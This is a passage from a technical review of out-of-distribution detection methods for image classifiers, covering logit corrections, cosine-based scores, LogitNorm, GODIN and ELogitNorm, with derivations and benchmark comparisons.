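ReAct improved on energy for four of the six classifiers, but its failure on EfficientNetV2 made its average FPR95 worse than energy's. Its average AUROC was still slightly better, at 81.6% against 80.7%. LTS made little difference. The plain maximum logit had a lower average FPR95 than ReAct and LTS, at 54.5%, and GEN, the generalised entropy score, was lower still, at 50.5%.

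Gursoy and Mansard found a similar pattern for ReAct in 2026. It raised the AUROC of energy from 82.7% to 85.5% on ResNet-50, from 70.7% to 77.5% on ViT-B/16 and from 77.3% to 81.9% on Swin-T, but lowered it from 92.1% to 83.6% on RegNet. This is further evidence that bounding the logits does not cause the gains. Detection became much worse on RegNet even though its features are non-negative, so clipping them limits the logits on both sides. It improved on the transformers, whose features can be negative, and clipping only the upper side of those features does not limit the logits in the same way.

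Gursoy and Mansard did not test LTS, but they did test SCALE, which takes the exponential of a similar ratio of feature sums. SCALE was their best method on ResNet-50, but its AUROC was lower than plain energy's on ViT-B/16 (67.0%) and Swin-T (70.7%). A developer would therefore have to check either correction on each network before relying on it.

### Subtracting the average logit of each class

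A classifier may give some classes higher logits than others regardless of the input. Gursoy and Mansard correct for this in TriScore, a detector that combines energy with two other signals. They average the logits of up to 5,000 ID validation images to get a vector μ with one entry per class, subtract μ from the logits of each test input, and compute the energy of the difference, called class-centred energy.

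Centring removes fixed differences between classes, but it cannot remove a logit shift that belongs to one input. We can see this by splitting both vectors into a mean and a remainder, z = m·**1** + u and μ = m_μ·**1** + u_μ. The negative energy of the centred logits is then

−E(z − μ) = m − m_μ + log Σ_j exp(u_j − u_μ,j)

Each score still includes all of the input's mean logit m. Subtracting m_μ shifts every score by the same amount, so only u_μ, the differences between the class averages, can change the ranking.

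For example, subtracting μ = (2, 0, 0, −1) from the logits (5, 1, 0, 0) gives (3, 1, 0, 1), with a negative energy of 3.28. Subtracting it from the shifted copy (2, −2, −3, −3) gives (0, −2, −3, −2), with a negative energy of 0.28. The two scores still differ by 3, as they did before centring. Removing the shift would require subtracting each input's own mean logit, which would leave a score that depends only on the probabilities.

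Gursoy and Mansard also compared standard and centred energy directly. The table shows AUROC in per cent, averaged with equal weight over five OOD sets, so the figures for standard energy differ slightly from the earlier near-and-far averages.

| Classifier | Standard energy | Class-centred energy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.0 | 82.0 |
| RegNet | 92.8 | 92.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.4 | 72.2 |
| Swin-T | 78.1 | 78.3 |
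| Average | 81.8 | 81.3 |

Centring made almost no difference on three networks and lowered performance by two points on ResNet-50, with the largest drop on the near-OOD set SSB-Hard (from 72.1% to 68.1%). The offsets between classes were therefore not an important source of error here. Gursoy and Mansard draw a similar conclusion and recommend centred energy only as part of TriScore, not as a replacement for standard energy.

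There is little sign that centring helps TriScore either. On images altered to make the classifier err, TriScore had the highest average AUROC of 16 methods, at 62% to 72% depending on the network. But centred energy alone scored 60.8% on these images, against 61.0% for standard energy. Gursoy and Mansard also tested combinations of TriScore's signals, but these tests do not isolate the effect of centring, because the results they list for energy alone are close to those of standard energy, not centred energy. On ordinary OOD sets, TriScore averaged 82.7%, behind seven of the 15 existing methods.

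### Separating direction from length

Without its bias, a logit is the product of two lengths and a cosine:

z_k = ‖w_k‖ · ‖h‖ · cos(w_k, h)

The cosine measures how closely the features point in the direction of the class's weight vector. Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, assume that the weight vectors have nearly equal lengths after training, which makes the maximum logit proportional to the largest cosine times the length of the features. They use each factor as a separate score, MaxCosine and MaxNorm. Their abstract calls the second factor the "logit norm", but it is the length of the feature vector h, not of the logit vector z.

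The table shows AUROC in per cent for a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with three losses and tested on six OOD sets. Focal loss gives more weight to examples the network classifies poorly, and centre loss pulls the features of each class towards their average.

| Training loss | MaxCosine | MaxNorm | Maximum logit | Weighted sum (DML) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.78 | 56.93 | 80.96 | 82.34 |
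| Focal | 81.52 | 43.85 | 80.18 | 83.14 |
| Centre | 78.96 | 64.88 | 78.98 | 80.34 |

The cosine alone does about as well as the maximum logit or slightly better, so most of the information is in the feature's direction. With focal loss, feature length does worse than chance because unfamiliar inputs tend to have longer features than familiar ones. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) likewise found that unfamiliar inputs can have features long enough to raise their scores. It also notes that these inputs score higher when the classifier assigns them to a class with a long weight vector or a large bias.

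A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so MaxCosine is bounded. The mean logit still affects it, because dividing by the vectors' lengths only rescales w̄·h, the term that the average class weight vector adds to every logit.

Discarding length also loses some information. The weighted sum, DML, adds λ times MaxCosine to MaxNorm, with λ tuned on random noise, and had a higher AUROC than either part under all three losses. For the network trained with cross-entropy, DML raised AUROC from 78.1% to 82.3% on iSUN but lowered it from 92.9% to 87.6% on LSUN-Crop, both sets of scene images. Its average FPR95 was slightly worse than that of the maximum logit (74.0% against 73.1%). On an ImageNet ResNet-50, DML was better than the maximum logit on both measures, with an AUROC of 87.3% against 86.6% and an FPR95 of 54.7% against 61.2%.

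LTS multiplies all logits by S(x), which leaves every cosine unchanged and in effect replaces the length ‖h‖ with S(x)·‖h‖. ReAct changes both the length and the cosines, because clipping a few features shortens the feature vector and changes its direction.

How well feature length separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs depends on how the network was trained. Zhang and Xiang retrained the WideResNet with a cosine classifier, whose logits are cosines multiplied by a constant, so training could no longer reduce the loss on easy examples by making their features longer. With cross-entropy, the AUROC of MaxNorm rose from 56.9% to 76.4%, and that of MaxCosine from 81.8% to 84.1%. With centre loss, MaxNorm reached 89.9%, above MaxCosine's 77.4%. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) also reports gains for two other corrections, ReAct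 and SCALE, on networks trained with its normalised loss.

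## Normalising the length of the logit vector during training

Developers who can retrain a classifier can change its loss function instead of correcting its logits afterwards. The best-known loss of this kind is LogitNorm, which divides each logit vector by its length before computing the cross-entropy. Wei, Xie and colleagues proposed it in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) because they found that ordinary cross-entropy makes logit vectors much longer than classification requires. The extra length makes the classifier overconfident on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

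### Why cross-entropy keeps lengthening the logits

Suppose we multiply all the logits of an input by the same number s > 1. This makes the logit vector longer without changing its direction. Wei and colleagues prove two propositions about this change. The first is that the predicted class c stays the same, because the largest logit is still the largest. The second is that the probability of that class never falls. We can see this by writing the probability as

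p_c = 1 / Σ_j exp(−s(z_c − z_j))

No difference z_c − z_j is negative, so a larger s can only shrink the terms of the sum.

If the predicted class is also the correct one, a longer vector therefore means a lower loss. Doubling the logits (5, 1, 0, 0) to (10, 2, 0, 0) reduces the loss from 0.03 to 0.0004 when the first class is correct. The classifier was already right, and the change teaches it nothing about which class to choose. If the second class is correct, doubling raises the loss from 4.03 to 8.00. In general, the loss changes with s at the rate

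Σ_j p_j z_j − z_y (at s = 1)

This is the average logit, weighted by the predicted probabilities, minus the correct logit. It is negative whenever the correct logit is the largest, unless all the logits are equal.

Most networks eventually classify nearly all their training examples correctly, so training lengthens the logits overall. If a model can separate the classes perfectly, no finite weights minimise cross-entropy, and *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) notes that the norm of the predictor must go to infinity to bring the loss to zero. Errors favour shorter logits. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) describes a classifier that refines its prediction over several steps, using the same weights at each one. Its early steps are ambiguous and confident mistakes there incur a large loss, so the best logit scale is finite.

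*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports the same pressure towards larger logits in networks that learn modular addition. After these networks fit their training data, their gradients align with a direction that mainly scales up the logits. Large logits and tiny losses together eventually cause rounding errors in the softmax.

Wei and colleagues tracked the mean length of the logit vector while training a 40-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. It increased to 12.80 for CIFAR-10 images and to 10.91 for house numbers from SVHN, which the network never saw in training. The network applies the same weights to both kinds of input, so weight changes that lengthen the logits of one tend to lengthen those of the other.

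The loss function strongly affects the length of the logit vector. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) compared losses in predictive-coding networks, which learn by reducing prediction errors at each layer. The mean logit length was 11.52 with cross-entropy and 0.78 with squared error. Squared error gives each logit a fixed target, so overshooting it raises the loss.

### The LogitNorm loss

Wei and colleagues start from a constrained problem: minimise the cross-entropy while keeping every logit vector at a fixed length α. Constraints of this kind are hard to enforce on a neural network, so they build the fixed length into the loss. For each training example, the computation has four steps:

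1. Compute the logits z as usual.
2. Compute their length ‖z‖, adding a tiny constant such as 10⁻⁷ to avoid division by zero.
3. Divide every logit by τ‖z‖, where τ is a temperature chosen before training.
4. Apply the softmax and cross-entropy to the result.

The loss for an example with correct class y is therefore

L = −log [ exp(z_y/(τ‖z‖)) / Σ_j exp(z_j/(τ‖z‖)) ]

The vector that enters the softmax always has length 1/τ, so only a change in the logit vector's direction can reduce the loss. With τ = 1, for example, (5, 1, 0, 0) and (10, 2, 0, 0) both become (0.98, 0.20, 0, 0), and both have a loss of 0.79 if the first class is correct.

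Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, had already used the same loss formula to improve the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers, which rose from 77.0% with cross-entropy to 77.8%. They also found that the resulting features worked less well for other tasks. Wei and colleagues' contribution was to use the loss for OOD detection.

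The temperature τ has to be small because a short vector cannot express much confidence. Each normalised logit lies between −1/τ and 1/τ, so the correct logit can exceed the others by at most 2/τ. This gives Wei and colleagues' lower bound on the loss:

L ≥ log(1 + (C − 1)·e^(−2/τ))

For ten classes and τ = 1, the lower bound on the loss is about 0.797. The real minimum is higher because reaching the bound would require one logit at 1/τ and all the others at −1/τ, which would give the vector a length of √C/τ instead of 1/τ. With length 1/τ, the correct class's logit can exceed all the others by at most √(C/(C − 1))/τ. For ten classes and τ = 1, this makes the minimum loss about 1.42, which corresponds to a confidence of only 24% on a perfectly classified image.

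Wei and colleagues searched values of τ from 0.001 to 0.05 and used 0.04 for CIFAR-10, which makes the normalised vector 25 units long. The minimum loss is below 10⁻⁸ throughout that range, so the bound explains why τ = 1 would be a poor choice but not why one value in the range should work better than another. To choose a value, they trained a network with each one and measured how well it detected images of random noise, which they acknowledge takes a lot of computation.

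### Why the gradient is perpendicular to the logits

Multiplying z by any positive number leaves the LogitNorm loss unchanged, so the loss has no slope in the direction of z:

z · ∇L = 0

The gradient with respect to the logits is thus perpendicular to the logit vector. We can also see this from its formula. Let p̃ be the softmax of the normalised logits and e_y the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Then

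∇L = (1/(τ‖z‖)) · (I − ẑẑᵀ)(p̃ − e_y), where ẑ = z/‖z‖

The last factor is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient for the normalised logits, and the matrix I − ẑẑᵀ removes its component along z. For (5, 1, 0, 0) with τ = 1 and the first class correct, the resulting gradient is about (−0.012, 0.060, 0.033, 0.033). Its dot product with the logits is 5 × (−0.012) + 1 × 0.060 = 0, so a small gradient descent step changes the length of the logit vector very slightly. The step also turns the vector towards the first class.

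In this example the entries of the gradient sum to 0.11, whereas the entries of a cross-entropy gradient always sum to zero. LogitNorm therefore acts on the mean logit m. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the softmax, but it does change ‖z‖ and so the number we divide by. Since ‖z‖² = C·m² + ‖u‖², a mean logit far from zero takes up part of the fixed length and leaves less for the differences between classes.

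Subtracting the mean m = 1.5 from the logits (5, 1, 0, 0) gives (3.5, −0.5, −1.5, −1.5), which has the same ordinary softmax probabilities but a LogitNorm loss of 0.68 instead of 0.79. For training examples that the network classifies correctly, the loss therefore pushes m towards zero. This means LogitNorm can change the sum of the class weight vectors, which plain gradient descent conserves under cross-entropy.

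*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) normalises a network's logits after training to help detect the network's errors. It subtracts each input's mean logit before dividing by the length, so the result depends only on the softmax probabilities.

### What happens at test time

LogitNorm normalises the logits only in the training loss. To detect OOD inputs, Wei and colleagues compute the softmax confidence or another score from the raw logit vector z, whose length can vary. The method therefore does not bound the energy or any individual logit of a new input. In the network trained on CIFAR-10, the mean length of z was 1.48 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.49 for SVHN images.

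The variation in length is useful because a short logit vector gives nearly uniform probabilities. With ten classes, a vector of length 1.48 gives a softmax confidence of at most 0.35, and one of length 0.49 at most 0.16. Wei and colleagues found that most SVHN images had a confidence near 0.1, the value for a uniform distribution over ten classes. They also show one ID and one OOD example that both had a confidence of 1.0 with the cross-entropy network. With the LogitNorm network, the ID example had a confidence of 0.66 and the OOD example 0.14. Normalising the test logits as in training would make every vector 25 units long again, so the length could no longer help to tell the inputs apart.

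However, normalising the logit vector makes the raw probabilities far too low for familiar inputs. The expected calibration error (ECE), a standard measure of this, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The table shows Wei and colleagues' ECE results in per cent, before and after they divided all logits by a single temperature fitted on validation data.

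| Training data | Loss | ECE, raw logits | ECE, rescaled logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 3.20 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | LogitNorm | 66.95 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 11.69 | 2.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | LogitNorm | 70.45 | 1.67 |

A calibration error of 67% in a network that classifies about 95% of its test images correctly implies an average confidence of roughly 28%. Rescaling the logits fixes this, and LogitNorm then has a slightly lower calibration error than cross-entropy. Normalising the logits at test time, as in training, also works. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, this reduced the ECE of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 58.7% to 4.1%. A developer who needs both detection and meaningful probabilities should therefore use the raw logits for detection and rescaled logits for the probabilities.

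### The results from 2022

Wei and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against six OOD sets: Textures, SVHN, iSUN, the scene collection Places365, and cropped and resized versions of LSUN, another scene collection. The table shows the average FPR95 for four scores. ODIN is the softmax confidence computed at a very high temperature, after a small change to the input that raises the confidence. GradNorm is computed from the size of gradients.

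| Score | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 49.52 | 15.65 | 79.82 | 58.35 |
| Negative energy | 26.82 | 19.14 | 70.87 | 65.46 |
| ODIN | 40.32 | 12.95 | 70.71 | 58.13 |
| GradNorm | 58.98 | 17.78 | 87.01 | 61.89 |

The often-quoted improvement of 34 points is for softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, a weak baseline. Energy was the best score on the cross-entropy network, at 26.82%, and ODIN was the best on the LogitNorm network, at 12.95%, so a developer who was already using the best score would have gained 14 points. Energy improved by less than 8 points and went from the best score to the worst.

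The gains also varied between test sets. On CIFAR-100, the FPR95 of softmax confidence dropped from 67.94% to 13.93% on cropped LSUN images but only from 81.09% to 80.20% on Places365. Classification accuracy hardly changed, at 94.69% against 94.75% on CIFAR-10 and 75.12% against 75.23% on CIFAR-100. Two other architectures had similar gains on CIFAR-10, where FPR95 dropped from 47.74% to 15.82% with ResNet-34 and from 50.41% to 18.57% with DenseNet.

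The energy results required a lower temperature than the usual T = 1. Wei and colleagues used T = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and T = 0.01 for CIFAR-100. We can see why by comparing two ten-class logit vectors with the mean lengths above, 1.48 and 0.49, each with a mean logit of zero and nine equal lower logits. At T = 1, their negative energies are 2.47 and 2.32, because the sum over ten small logits depends mostly on the number of classes. At T = 0.1, the negative energies are 1.40 and 0.47, close to the largest logit in each vector, and the difference between them grows from 0.15 to 0.93.

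A logit shift adds its full amount to the energy at either temperature. At T = 1, a shift of 0.15 would cancel the difference between these two inputs. Shorter logit vectors can therefore make energy more sensitive to shifts, relative to the signal it is meant to detect. Energy also no longer has the advantage of having no setting to tune.

### Why penalising length does not have the same effect

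If long logits cause overconfidence, a simpler remedy would be to add a penalty on length to the cross-entropy:

L = −log p_y + λ‖z‖

Wei and colleagues trained the same WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with this loss, which the table compares with the other two. The lengths are means over CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, and the detection results use softmax confidence.

| Loss | Length, CIFAR-10 | Length, SVHN | Ratio | FPR95, SVHN | FPR95, six sets |
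|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 1.17 | 50.33 | 49.52 |
| Logit penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.09 | 62.02 | 57.62 |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 3.02 | 8.03 | 15.65 |

For familiar images, the penalty shortened the logits almost as much as LogitNorm did, but detection was worse than with cross-entropy, with average AUROC falling from 91.55% to 73.27%. Short logits alone therefore don't explain why LogitNorm works.

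A possible explanation is that the penalty divided the mean length by nearly the same factor for both datasets, 6.7 for CIFAR-10 and 6.3 for SVHN. Dividing every logit by the same constant would not change how inputs rank by maximum logit, so a nearly equal reduction should not help much. At lengths of 1.90 and 1.74, softmax confidence can be at most 0.45 and 0.41, so the classifier is less confident about all images, including those from CIFAR-10. LogitNorm instead divided the two mean lengths by 8.6 and 22, which left CIFAR-10 images with logit vectors three times as long on average as those of SVHN images.

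These ratios compare only the mean lengths and do not show how widely lengths vary within each group, which also affects how often a threshold leads to errors. The ratios for the penalty and cross-entropy are close, so they cannot explain why the penalty did so much worse.

Part of the reason may be that the penalised network trained badly. Wei and colleagues list λ = 0.05 for this experiment. At that value, the penalised loss for a ten-class example whose logits point in the ideal direction is lowest at a length of about 4.9, much longer than the 1.90 they measured. They also report that networks with this penalty were hard to optimise and sometimes failed to converge when λ was large. Length penalties do not always cause this difficulty. Kornblith and colleagues penalised the squared length and reached 77.7% accuracy on ImageNet, better than plain cross-entropy, though they did not test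 OOD detection. The ablation is therefore good evidence that shortening the logits is not enough, but weaker evidence that no length penalty could help.

It is less clear why LogitNorm shortens the logit vectors of unfamiliar inputs in particular, because the loss does not depend on their length and training includes no unfamiliar inputs. Wei and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation to future work. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* connects the effect to a collapse of the features towards the origin, which its loss, ELogitNorm, is designed to prevent.

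### GODIN and other cosine-based logits

Earlier methods also separated the scale of the logits from their direction, but did so with an extra output of the network. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, replaced each logit with the cosine between the features h and the class weight vector w_i, multiplied by a scale s(x):

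z_i = s(x)·cos(w_i, h)

The network predicts the scale s(x) from each input's features, using a small added layer followed by an exponential. Training can thus still lower the loss by raising s(x), but this does not affect the cosines. At test time, the detector ignores the scale and uses the largest cosine as its score. None of its settings need tuning on OOD data. The change lowered the accuracy of a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 from 81.0% to 78.5%, and Techapanurak and colleagues suggest keeping a second, standard network for classification if this drop matters.

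GODIN has almost the same structure but a different rationale. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, point out that a classifier's probabilities take for granted that the input is in-distribution. By the rule for conditional probability,

p(y | in, x) = p(y, in | x) / p(in | x)

An unfamiliar input might have a probability of 0.1 of being in-distribution, and of 0.09 of being both in-distribution and a cat. The classifier outputs the quotient of the second probability and the first, which gives a high confidence of 0.9. Hsu and colleagues therefore build each logit as a quotient h_i(x)/g(x), with separate outputs for the numerator and the denominator, and use the largest h_i(x) as the detection score. They tried inner products, distances and cosines for h_i(x), and found cosines the most robust.

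The training data contains nothing that identifies unfamiliar inputs, so the two outputs need not match the two probabilities. Hsu and colleagues say only that the structure encourages such a split. In their tests, the cosine version, combined with a small change to each input, raised the AUROC of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 from 78.1% to 95.9% with SVHN as the out-of-distribution data.

The method detected new classes less well than new styles on DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. A network trained with it on photographs of some classes had an AUROC of 69.8% against photographs of other classes, below the 75.1% of plain softmax confidence. Against sketches of the training classes, the AUROC rose from 75.5% to 84.5%.

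LogitNorm, GODIN and the scaled cosine all use a different divisor or multiplier for each input during training and drop it at test time. The remaining cosine score is bounded and contains no information about length, while LogitNorm leaves the raw logits, which are unbounded and whose length is informative. Zhang and Xiang's finding that feature length is a better detection score after training with a cosine classifier fits the same pattern.

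Wei and colleagues compared LogitNorm with GODIN on CIFAR-10 and found an average FPR95 of 15.65% against 25.24%. According to the caption of their results, LogitNorm used the ODIN score, but 15.65% is its result with softmax confidence, and its result with ODIN was 12.95%. They also describe GODIN with an exponential in the denominator g(x), as in Techapanurak and colleagues' scale, whereas Hsu and colleagues used a sigmoid, which keeps g(x) between 0 and 1. If the code followed the description, they did not test quite the original GODIN.

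### Later tests on more datasets

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) retested about 40 methods under a common protocol, which excludes the resized LSUN images because they contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. Techapanurak and colleagues found that the widely used version of the cropped LSUN images has a black frame two pixels wide, which a detector could also pick up. These flaws do not explain LogitNorm's gains in 2022, because without the two LSUN sets the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 still falls from 55.3% to 20.1%, a larger drop than with them.

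The choice of near or far test sets matters more. The table shows the AUROC of softmax confidence, in per cent, under the OpenOOD protocol. The model is a ResNet-18 for the first three datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training data | Near, cross-entropy | Near, LogitNorm | Far, cross-entropy | Far, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.7 | 96.7 |
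| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 | 82.7 | 90.1 | 93.0 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 74.6 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

LogitNorm improved far-OOD detection on all four datasets by three to six points. It improved near-OOD detection only on CIFAR-10 and made it slightly worse on the other three. The drop on ImageNet came from SSB-Hard (72.1% to 67.5%), while detection on NINCO improved a little (80.0% to 81.7%). Wei and colleagues' six test sets contained scenes, textures and house numbers, which are all far from the objects in CIFAR, so their experiments could not have revealed the weakness in near-OOD detection.

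On the far-OOD sets, GODIN had a higher AUROC than LogitNorm for CIFAR-100 (85.7%) but a lower one for the other three datasets. On ImageNet, GODIN's far-OOD AUROC of 85.5% was barely above that of cross-entropy, and its near-OOD AUROC was only 70.8%.

The retests also found small losses of accuracy that were less visible in 2022. LogitNorm reduced accuracy from 95.1% to 94.3% on CIFAR-10, from 77.3% to 76.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 86.4% to 86.0% on ImageNet-200. On ImageNet, accuracy was slightly higher with LogitNorm than with cross-entropy (76.5% against 76.2%). For that dataset, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks when no official trained version was available.

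Retraining with LogitNorm does not always work better than clipping a standard network's features with ReAct. On ImageNet, ReAct had an AUROC of 77.4% on the near sets and 93.7% on the far sets, higher on both than LogitNorm with softmax confidence. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm did better, with 92.3% and 96.7% compared with ReAct's 87.1% and 90.4%.

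## What logit constraints do to the features beneath them

LogitNorm changes the loss on the logits, but training can lower that loss only by changing the network's weights, and through them its features. The logits are z = Wh + b, where h is the feature vector and W is the final layer's weight matrix. If the loss has gradient g with respect to the logits, it has gradient Wᵀg with respect to the features, so the effect of a logit constraint on the features depends on W.

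### Feature differences that never reach the logits

Suppose a network has three features and two classes, with class weight vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and no biases. The features (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50) both give the logits (2, 1). The third feature's direction lies in the null space of the class weight matrix W, which is the set of directions that W maps to zero. Every network with more features than classes has such directions. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so with ten classes at least 502 independent directions have no effect on the logits. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020) point out in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* that a network gives the same outputs for two inputs whose features differ only in a null-space component.

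A loss that depends only on the logits doesn't directly change the part of the features in the null space of W. Its gradient with respect to the features, Wᵀg, is a weighted sum of the class weight vectors, which are all perpendicular to the null space. The null-space part can change only as a side effect of changes to the weights in earlier layers.

Other directions in feature space have only a weak effect on the logits. Each singular value of W measures how much the logits change per unit of change in the features along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, examined a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The direction with the smallest non-zero singular value almost perfectly matched the one that adds the same amount to every logit. They suggest that W becomes insensitive to this direction because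 it doesn't affect the loss. Weight decay would have this effect, since it shrinks the sum of the class weight vectors towards zero.

### Feature collapse under LogitNorm

In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, Ding, Liu and colleagues describe two kinds of feature collapse under LogitNorm. The first is dimensional collapse. When they trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with LogitNorm, several singular values of the training features' covariance matrix were close to zero, so the features varied along only a few directions.

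The second is a collapse towards the origin. To see it directly, they trained a ResNet-18 with only two features and plotted them. House numbers from SVHN clustered near the origin, while CIFAR-10 images lay further out. Unfamiliar inputs tend to have short feature vectors under cross-entropy too, but Ding and colleagues argue that LogitNorm strengthens the tendency. Their argument uses an inequality between the lengths of the logit and feature vectors:

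σ_min‖h‖ − ‖b‖ ≤ ‖z‖ ≤ σ_max‖h‖ + ‖b‖

Here σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest singular values of W. If the singular values are similar and the biases are small, ‖z‖ is nearly proportional to ‖h‖, the distance of the features from the origin, so dividing the logits by ‖z‖ is much like dividing them by ‖h‖. The biases were small, with ‖b‖ between 0.05 and 0.35.

The upper limit always holds, but the lower one fails when W has a null space, because a long feature vector inside it adds nothing to the logits. Setting σ_min to zero repairs the inequality, but the lower limit is then zero, which any length satisfies. The proportionality between feature and logit lengths is therefore not proven, though a plot of the two supports it empirically.

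It is also unclear whether collapse towards the origin is a fault. LogitNorm detects unfamiliar inputs by their short logit vectors, which short features can produce. Evidence on other kinds of collapse is mixed. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that centre loss made OOD detection worse, but also cites earlier work in which feature normalisation caused early collapse and improved detection.

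### Dividing by the distance to the decision boundaries

ELogitNorm replaces the length in LogitNorm's divisor with a distance to decision boundaries. The boundary between the predicted class c and another class i is the set of feature vectors that give both classes the same logit. The distance from h to this boundary is the difference between the two logits divided by the distance between the two weight vectors. ELogitNorm averages this over the other classes:

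D(h) = (1/(C − 1)) Σ_{i≠c} (z_c − z_i) / ‖w_c − w_i‖

L = −log [ exp(z_y/D(h)) / Σ_j exp(z_j/D(h)) ]

Suppose a classifier has two features, no biases and three classes with the weight vectors (3, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4), and the first class is correct. The features (5, 0) give the logits (15, 0, 0). The first weight vector is 5 units from each of the others, so the features are 15/5 = 3 units from both of the first class's boundaries, and D is 3. The divided logits are (5, 0, 0) and the loss is 0.013. The features (5, 1) give the logits (15, 4, −4) and are 2.2 units from the boundary with the second class and 3.8 from the boundary with the third. D is still 3, but the divided logits are (5, 1.33, −1.33), and the loss rises to 0.027 because the features are closer to the second class's boundary.

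Doubling the features to (10, 0) doubles both the logits and D, so the loss stays at 0.013. As with LogitNorm, making the features longer does not directly lower the loss, at least when the biases are negligible. Doubling all the weights doubles the logits but not D. The length of the weight vectors can therefore set the scale of the normalized logits, as the temperature does in LogitNorm, and ELogitNorm has no temperature to tune.

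D depends only on differences between logits, so adding a constant to every logit changes their mean but not the ELogitNorm loss. The same is true of ordinary cross-entropy. LogitNorm, however, pushes the mean logit towards zero on correctly classified examples.

Ding and colleagues also give a geometric reason why ELogitNorm should prevent collapse. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, D is zero on a 503-dimensional set of feature vectors, whereas ‖h‖ is zero only at the origin. But LogitNorm divides by ‖z‖, not ‖h‖, and ‖z‖ is zero on a 502-dimensional set, where Wh = −b. The set for D has one more dimension because adding the same constant to every logit leaves D unchanged. The measured singular values are therefore better evidence, and they were more evenly spread with ELogitNorm than with LogitNorm.

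### Results with ELogitNorm

Ding and colleagues followed the OpenOOD protocol and used the same architectures as the retests of LogitNorm. The table shows the FPR95 of softmax confidence for cross-entropy (CE), LogitNorm (LN) and ELogitNorm (ELN).

| Training data | Near, CE | Near, LN | Near, ELN | Far, CE | Far, LN | Far, ELN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.17 | 29.34 | 26.49 | 31.72 | 13.81 | 13.73 |
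| CIFAR-100 | 54.80 | 62.89 | 59.48 | 58.70 | 53.61 | 46.86 |
| ImageNet-200 | 54.82 | 56.46 | 54.99 | 35.43 | 26.11 | 25.08 |
| ImageNet | 65.68 | 68.56 | 64.54 | 51.45 | 31.32 | 27.74 |

On ImageNet, LogitNorm provides most of the far-OOD gain over cross-entropy, and ELogitNorm adds 3.6 points. Near-OOD AUROC falls from 76.02% with cross-entropy to 74.62% with LogitNorm, but rises to 76.88% with ELogitNorm. ELogitNorm's near-OOD improvement over cross-entropy comes entirely from NINCO, where AUROC rises from 79.95% to 83.24%, since AUROC on SSB-Hard falls from 72.09% to 70.52%.

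On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm and ELogitNorm perform almost equally well. Averaging the paper's results for the individual test sets gives ELogitNorm 28.6% on near-OOD data and 14.4% on far-OOD data, slightly worse than the averages the paper lists.

Using a better scoring function on an ordinary network can also outperform retraining with ELogitNorm. In Zöngür and colleagues' comparison, SCALE on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 had a near-OOD AUROC of 81.36% and a far-OOD FPR95 of 16.53%, both much better than ELogitNorm with softmax confidence.

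One aim of ELogitNorm was to work with many post-hoc scores, and on CIFAR-10 it does. SCALE's far-OOD AUROC rose from 86.46% to 96.94%, its FPR95 fell from 67.49% to 13.18%, and all six scores had far-OOD AUROCs within half a point of each other. Results on the other datasets are less favourable. The table shows the change in AUROC, in percentage points, when ELogitNorm replaces cross-entropy. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training features, and fDBD measures the distance to the decision boundaries.

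| Score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | −0.6 | +6.8 | −0.3 | +3.5 |
| ReAct | −2.7 | +4.7 | −3.3 | +0.8 |
| KNN | −0.1 | +0.4 | +1.2 | +2.9 |
| GEN | −2.3 | +4.9 | −2.0 | +1.5 |
| fDBD | −1.7 | +5.3 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| SCALE | −2.1 | +3.5 | −4.0 | +1.2 |

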